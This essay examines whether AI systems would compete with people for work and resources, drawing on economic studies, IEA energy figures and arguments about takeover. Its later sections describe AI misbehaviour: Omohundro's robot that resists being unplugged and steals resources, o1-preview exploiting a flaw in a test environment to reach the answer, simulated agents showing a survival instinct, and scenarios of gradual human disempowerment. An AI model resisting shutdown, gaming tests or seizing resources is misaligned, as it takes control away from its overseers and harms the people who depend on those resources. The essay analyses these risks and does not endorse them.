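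Restrepo compares machines and people to two trading partners, one much larger than the other. The larger partner usually makes both goods and sets their prices, rather than specialising in one and leaving the other to the smaller partner. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which need not. In his account, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, but its pay cannot rise above the cost of automating it.

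Total wages in this model are still at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the market has to offer them at least that much in total. But this result applies to workers as a group, and some could lose a great deal. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would need land and energy, and the owners of machines might outbid its workers for both. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AGI to help expand the supply.

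How quickly work changes depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, people move gradually out of automated tasks. If it is plentiful and the obstacle is finding the right algorithm, wages can drop suddenly when someone finds it. Two equally skilled workers might then have very different incomes for years because researchers learned to automate one of their jobs first.

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had only said good jobs were possible, and that they depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips limits only AI, while a shortage of energy or land affects people too. Barnett expects the shared resources to matter most in the end. Neither outcome depends on whether the machines think like us.

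Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. Barnett's earlier article also mentions government payments and charity. This could work, but it depends on who owns the investments and whether the owners keep agreeing to share. Brynjolfsson warned about this dependence on owners.

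Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have without it, so AI might raise a plumber's wages while lowering an accountant's.

### Programmers

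AI has changed programming more than most jobs. He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After comparing AI users with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimated that AI was associated with a gain of about 46%. They are unsure of the exact size because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

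People then had trouble keeping up with the extra code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and compared adopters of AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The effect became smaller at each stage between writing code and releasing a finished program:

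| Stage | Output with all three generations of AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, while a very high one would mean that either could replace the other. If both matter equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

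output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code and H is the human effort, and both begin at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

So AI and programmers were strong complements in this period, even though AI was doing a large part of the programmers' old job. But that can change when AI takes over the next stage of the work. The company that He and colleagues studied had already moved much of its reviewing to machines within a year. Similarly, farms used horses alongside early tractors until tractors could cultivate maize.

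Neither study measured what happened to programmers' jobs or pay. An increase in code may be a poor guide to either, since Demirer and colleagues found that developers released more new apps but total use of new apps did not rise. The studies also did not compare AI that thinks like a programmer with AI that doesn't, so we can't tell from them whether thinking like a programmer made the tools better substitutes for one.

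### Call centres

Chatbots can answer many of the questions that customers ask call centres, yet Fortune (2026) reported in May that employment in offshore call centres was still rising.

One possible reason is that AI makes it easier to trade work between countries that speak different languages. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If something similar is happening here, the same software could cause an agent in Ohio to lose a job and help one in Manila find work, as Agrawal and colleagues would expect.

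Other researchers told Fortune that the industry will survive because of AI's weaknesses. If AI creates offshore jobs by removing language barriers, better AI may create more of them. But if the jobs exist only because AI can't yet do them well, they may disappear as AI improves, just as the horse lost its advantage at weeding maize. Rising employment fits both explanations and doesn't show how many jobs there would have been without AI.

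### Work that people want done by people

Some customers care who did the work. In an experiment Imas described, people offered real money for an art print. They offered much more when they thought a person had made it and it was the only copy. If there were 500 copies, offers for the human print fell a lot, while offers for the AI print stayed about the same. Imas suggests that buyers of the single human print were paying for a connection with the artist.

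He thinks people might differ from horses in this way. A farmer cared only about getting the field ploughed, but a patient may want a doctor to deliver a diagnosis even if machines did every other part of the job. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes a coffee chain that is hiring more baristas per shop and removing some of its automation. A preference like this could preserve a job even after a machine became better at nearly all of its tasks.

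Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. Few parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. He is probably right about medicine, where the result matters most. His argument is weaker for the art print, because who made it is part of what the buyer wants, and a better picture by a machine would not provide that.

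Nobody has good data on how much work is like the print. Trammell expects such work to be a small share of the economy. He imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 trying to predict what people would buy once horses, yurts and yogurt became cheap. The economist might have concluded that everyone would spend their money on singers, since only people could sing. Instead, people invented many new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny.

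Workers could still earn good incomes from a small share of the economy. Wages now make up about 60% of it. If the economy grew a hundredfold and wages fell to 1% of it, total wages would be about two-thirds higher than today. But people would have to keep spending that 1% on each other's work, even with far more alternatives.

Human-like thinking does little to help a machine take this kind of work if customers want a person and know they are getting a machine. Human-like behaviour might help more if customers couldn't tell. How much of this work stays with people may therefore depend on whether sellers have to say when a machine did it.

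## Would machines unlike us still compete with us for resources?

Tractors replaced horses in farm work but did not compete with them for food. A machine could also do the reverse, using land or electricity that people need without taking their jobs. How it thinks might then matter no more to people than a mouse's way of thinking matters to a farmer whose grain it eats.

### Four combinations of mind and needs

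Two kinds of creature can differ in how they think and in how much their needs overlap. The examples of Neanderthals and bonobos come from *The Limits to AIs*, an essay that the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with Claude's help.

| Minds | Needs | Example | Competition to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Similar | Modern humans and Neanderthals | Strong |
| Alike | Different | Humans and bonobos | Weak, unless one wants the other's habitat |
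| Different | Similar | Farmers and locusts | Strong, over crops |
| Different | Different | Humans and deep-sea tube worms | Almost none |

Bardi thinks the Neanderthals died out because our ancestors needed many of the same things and left too little for them, not because our ancestors exterminated them. But the Neanderthals were also few in number and lived through sharp changes of climate, which could explain their disappearance instead. He thinks bonobos survived because people didn't want to live in the trees of a hot, wet forest. Bonobos are now endangered, though, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forest, so having different needs gives a species little protection when another wants its habitat for some other purpose.

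An AI system's needs can change more easily than an animal's. If a company runs a very human-like model in a data centre on a town's grid, the model competes with the town for electricity. If the company moves the model to a satellite with its own solar panels, that competition ends, although the model thinks exactly as before. The same would be true of a model whose thinking nobody understood.

How similarly two rivals think can still affect how they treat each other. Unlike locusts, a rival that understands promises can make agreements with people, but it can also deceive them.

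### What people and machines both use

People and machines both use electricity, land, water and materials such as copper. Only people need food and oxygen, and only machines need chips to stay in existence, though people also want chips for their phones and cars. These differences protect us from competition less than they seem to, because one resource can often produce several things. For example, a field can grow wheat for people or hold solar panels that power machines.

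The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

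Data centres' electricity use is growing much faster than that of other users, but from a small base. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that total electricity use grew by 3%. That is more than 800 TWh, of which data centres accounted for only about a twelfth. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes nearly 45% of the year's growth to buildings, a category that includes air conditioners and household appliances as well as data centres.

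Better efficiency has not reduced AI's total energy use. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If every ordinary internet search became a simple AI query, the world's searches would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, and people keep finding uses for both.

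For now, a shortage of equipment limits the machines' growth more than a shortage of energy does. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the bottlenecks, and the agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Some of these shortages affect people directly, because a transformer that goes to a data centre cannot go to a new housing estate.

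Competition for resources is strongest locally. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Developers probably won't build all of them. The IEA also reports that communities are resisting data centres because of their environmental effects and fears of higher electricity bills.

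Those fears are justified in some places and not in others. Where supply is tight, a data centre can force a utility to build new power stations and lines, which may raise everyone's bills. Where there is spare capacity, a large and steady customer can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. The data centre would then help the town, as some species of algae help others.

These disputes are between two groups of people, because a company decides where to put the machines and pays for their electricity. That could change if machines began to acquire resources for themselves.

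### Room for both

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after animals and plants evolved, and that some of them came to live in animals' guts. The essay suggests that since machines need neither oxygen nor food, perhaps we could persuade them to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us.

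*How to Survive and Thrive in the AI Apocalypse* (Schnurer, 2024) adds that several species have prospered beside humans by getting us to work for them. Maize is one, but it prospers because people want to eat it. Farmers ploughed up most of the wild grasses that grew on the same land.

Machines with very different needs from ours would have less reason to take the resources we use, but, worryingly, they would also have less reason to look after them. Anyone who has to breathe has a reason to keep the air breathable. A machine that doesn't need oxygen lacks that reason, and might run better in dry air with no oxygen to corrode its parts.

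Bardi develops the idea of separation further. He expects machines to rely on solar power, which could leave people "paneled out" as panels replace farms. That danger is remote at present. Averaged over a year, the best sites on Earth receive about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. Panels that convert a fifth of it would need to cover about 1,400 square kilometres to power the world's data centres, slightly less than the area of Greater London. That area would have to double about 15 times to match the world's roughly 48 million square kilometres of farmland. At one doubling every five years, roughly the growth the IEA expects up to 2030, that would take about 75 years.

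Bardi thinks machines would stop well short of that. Trees shade out grass in most places, but grass survives on mountains above the height where trees can grow. He expects a similar "treeline" between machines and people. Deserts suit solar panels and have few people, while cloudy forests, monsoon valleys and high latitudes don't suit panels well. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for humans.

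The comparison is flawed because trees cannot live above the treeline, while a solar panel still works in Scotland, only less well. If electricity is valuable enough, somebody will install panels on less sunny land. Bardi accepts that this could happen, so his argument depends on machines having a better place to operate.

He thinks they will have one in space, where a panel at our distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre without nights or clouds. That is nearly seven times as much as at the best sites on Earth, though the extra sunlight has to pay for the launch. Getting rid of heat is also harder, because there is no air or water to carry it away. The most that a surface can radiate is

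P / A = σT⁴

where P is the power, A is the area, T is the temperature above absolute zero and σ is a constant. At 27 °C this comes to about 460 watts per square metre. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need more than a square kilometre of radiators, even if they gave off heat from both sides and absorbed none from the Sun. Bardi regards heat and radiation damage as solvable problems. He is less sure where the machines would get their minerals.

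Even his peaceful outcome is hard on humans, who would keep only part of their fundamental niche. Machines would mine whatever we had not already dug up, and we would live in smaller numbers with simpler technology, partly by recycling the ruins of cities.

### Can a dependent machine be a rival?

In 2023 four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that machines are not in a position to wipe us out. They describe three ways one species can cause another's extinction: competing for its resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They write that "None of these three cases apply to AI as it stands". People supply AI with energy, chips and networks, it cannot physically hunt us, and its effect on the climate is up to us.

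They also deny that the more intelligent species tends to win. In the late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction, which killed many animals that were presumably more intelligent than plants. They argue that a superintelligent AI would see that it depended on us, as we depend on plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve us.

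One published reply argues that AI depends on people today but won't always. Countries have reasons to give AI more control over their infrastructure, because doing so may give them an economic or military advantage over rivals. The reply also gives the example of rhinos, which people drove towards extinction without malice, because some buyers believed the horns had medicinal powers.

Richards and colleagues anticipate part of this when they say that a superintelligent AI might decide humans were a drain on resources if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines and shipping to chip factories and power stations. They expect full automation to take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software, and they think each step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. So the two sides mainly disagree about whether people would use those chances.

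The Devonian example also weakens the reassurance. Plants may have helped to kill fish as a side effect of growing, even though they neither hunted fish nor competed with them for food. This would have required no intelligence or hostility.

### Do most goals lead to taking resources?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would try to acquire resources whatever their goals were. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It would play better with more computing power, and it could use money to hire tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If it were unplugged, it would win no more games, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it. Omohundro expects advanced AI systems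 to take what others own "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", unless their goals contradict this.

Philosophers call acquiring resources a convergent instrumental goal because it helps with many different final goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to define the idea mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. On this view, an entirely alien mind could still want the same copper we do, because copper is useful for almost anything.

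If resources are plentiful elsewhere, such a machine might seem to have no reason to bother with ours. Yudkowsky has argued that this is a mistake. Seen from the Sun, Earth blocks only a tiny share of the sky:

R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would have to give up less than one part in two billion of its energy to leave a gap for us. But the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune of $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't hand $77 to everyone who would like it. The sacrifice is small, but the machine still needs a reason to make it.

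The argument applies to Bardi's hopeful expectation that machines in space will leave the Earth mostly in peace. He mentions the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of collecting all of a star's light. If machines did this around our Sun, they would not need to compete for our land, but no sunlight would reach the Earth.

The disagreement comes down to a comparison. If an agent has resources r, it gains by taking Earth's share e when

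U(r + e) − U(r) > c + w

Here U measures how well the agent can achieve its other goals with a given amount of resources, c is the downside of taking the share, including any risk of a fight, and w is how much the agent values leaving people alone. If each doubling of its resources is equally useful to the agent, the left side shrinks as r grows but never reaches zero. Abundance then protects us only if c or w is above zero, though neither has to be large.

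Yudkowsky doesn't think trade would give a machine enough reason to leave us our sunlight. People would have to offer something that the machine couldn't get more efficiently by taking the sunlight and using it. He points out that Europeans could have traded with Native Americans, but taking their land was often more profitable.

A machine with modest aims might stop once it had enough, which would make the left side zero. Yudkowsky answers that a company would replace such a machine with a more ambitious and profitable one. He cites a hacking test of o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. The computer it was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the computer, and had the copy print out the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but it isn't evidence that the model wanted computers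 for itself, because it stopped once it had done the task.

Recent philosophical work has weakened Omohundro's claim but not refuted it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predictions of catastrophe need a strong version of the claim, which its leading defences do not establish. An agent may find a resource useful without being willing to do serious harm to get it, just as most people find money useful but never rob a bank.

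Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea but doubts how much it can predict, because we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, a billion dollars is better than command of an army for some purposes and worse for others. Tarsney thinks the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind than that of present systems.

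| Argument | Assumption about motives | Assumption about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will prefer space (Bardi) | They seek the best returns and leave poorer places alone | Energy in space is cheap enough to repay the launch |
| Machines need us (Richards and colleagues) | They want to keep running and understand what that takes | They cannot maintain themselves without people |
| Most goals need resources (Omohundro) | More resources always help, and nothing in the goal counts against harming people | Nobody can make theft too costly |
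| Abundance won't save us (Yudkowsky) | At least one powerful machine always wants more and doesn't care about us | Taking Earth's share costs less than it is worth |

Different assumptions among these can be true at different times. A machine might need people for 50 years and then stop needing them. Omohundro proposes giving machines cooperative goals, which would raise w, and enforcing laws against them, which would raise c only while someone is strong enough to enforce those laws.

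### Would human-like motives be safer?

An indifferent machine has a w of zero. Human motives could make w positive, because people often care about strangers and even other species. A very rich machine would need to care only a little to leave us enough to live on. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing our food takes far more, but still only a fraction of the total.

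Human motives can also make w negative, since people sometimes accept a loss to hurt a rival. People may also compete over status, even when resources are abundant. If two neighbours each want the bigger house, they can't both be satisfied, however large their houses are. Machines with human-like motives might therefore compete with us even if they needed different resources.

Fellow feeling doesn't reliably protect the weaker side either. Most people wish chickens no harm, yet farmers keep billions of them in crowded sheds because customers want cheap meat. Bardi is more hopeful and ends his essay by predicting that machines will be merciful, like the Hain, an ancient civilisation in Ursula Le Guin's novels that helps younger species without ruling them. But in his reading, the Hain learned restraint from their own past catastrophes, so their example is a reason to expect mercy only from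 machines that have learned a similar lesson.

Language models may already have picked up some rivalry from humans. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which agents gathered energy and could share it, reproduce or attack each other. The researchers report that the agents behaved as if they had a survival instinct, although nobody had told them to survive. The agents had no real need for the energy, so they may have been mimicking human behaviour in their training data.

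Scientific American's essay suggests that people could supply the wish to dominate even if AI lacks it, so the machine's own motives might hardly matter. This could happen in a partnership such as a company with a human owner and machines that do its research and run its operations.

I doubt that being like humans would in itself make machines safer. Omohundro compares his chess robot to a human sociopath, who has familiar abilities and ambitions but lacks concern for others. Evolution gave people both that concern and envy, and we would want a machine to have only the concern.

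### Losing influence without a fight

Machines could also end up with most of the resources without wanting them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how this could happen in a 2025 position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part, and that they lose much of this reason as AI replaces people in these roles.

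Governments are the clearest example. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes loses revenue when they are ill, uneducated or on strike, but a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies can neglect its citizens and still pay its bills. AI may also give the state more influence over what people read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Citizens who lost influence in one part of life would then find it harder to keep it in others.

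Competition makes the process harder to stop. Scientific American's essay describes two imaginary countries run by AI, one devoted to its people's pleasure and the other spending less on people and more on technology. The second grows stronger and might eventually take over the first. This could happen even if neither country's machines hate anyone and they all do exactly what their institutions require. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough to make each AI system follow its designers' intentions. They warn that the process could end in human extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish.

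In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing, because people without wages could still live on investments and on taxes on any wages paid to machines. They could also still use their money to reward films and ideas that were good for them. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence, but he doesn't see why a few dozen political leaders and company heads, with truthful AI to warn them, would let themselves lose it too. He thinks it is more likely that a small group of people gains extreme power, or that machines with bad aims seize it.

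That distinction matters less to everyone outside the small group. Kulveit also replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. British tax collectors still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King no longer decides how to spend the money. Critics of this example answered that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown.

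In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects mainly that people would resist. Jedlička argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose control include plenty of feedback that worsens the loss but hardly any that slows it, as if people would watch passively. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička can imagine society splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and a movement of people it has harmed. The outcome may also differ between countries, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

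Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth, since billions of people are unlikely to lose their influence without a struggle. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that pressure weakens as machines take over more of the work, so protests are more likely to succeed if they come early.

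Davidson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the slow pace. He thinks much of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. Waiting is reasonable for problems that remain reversible, but it is riskier for decisions such as who owns the power stations, because owners who no longer need anyone else's labour may be hard to persuade.
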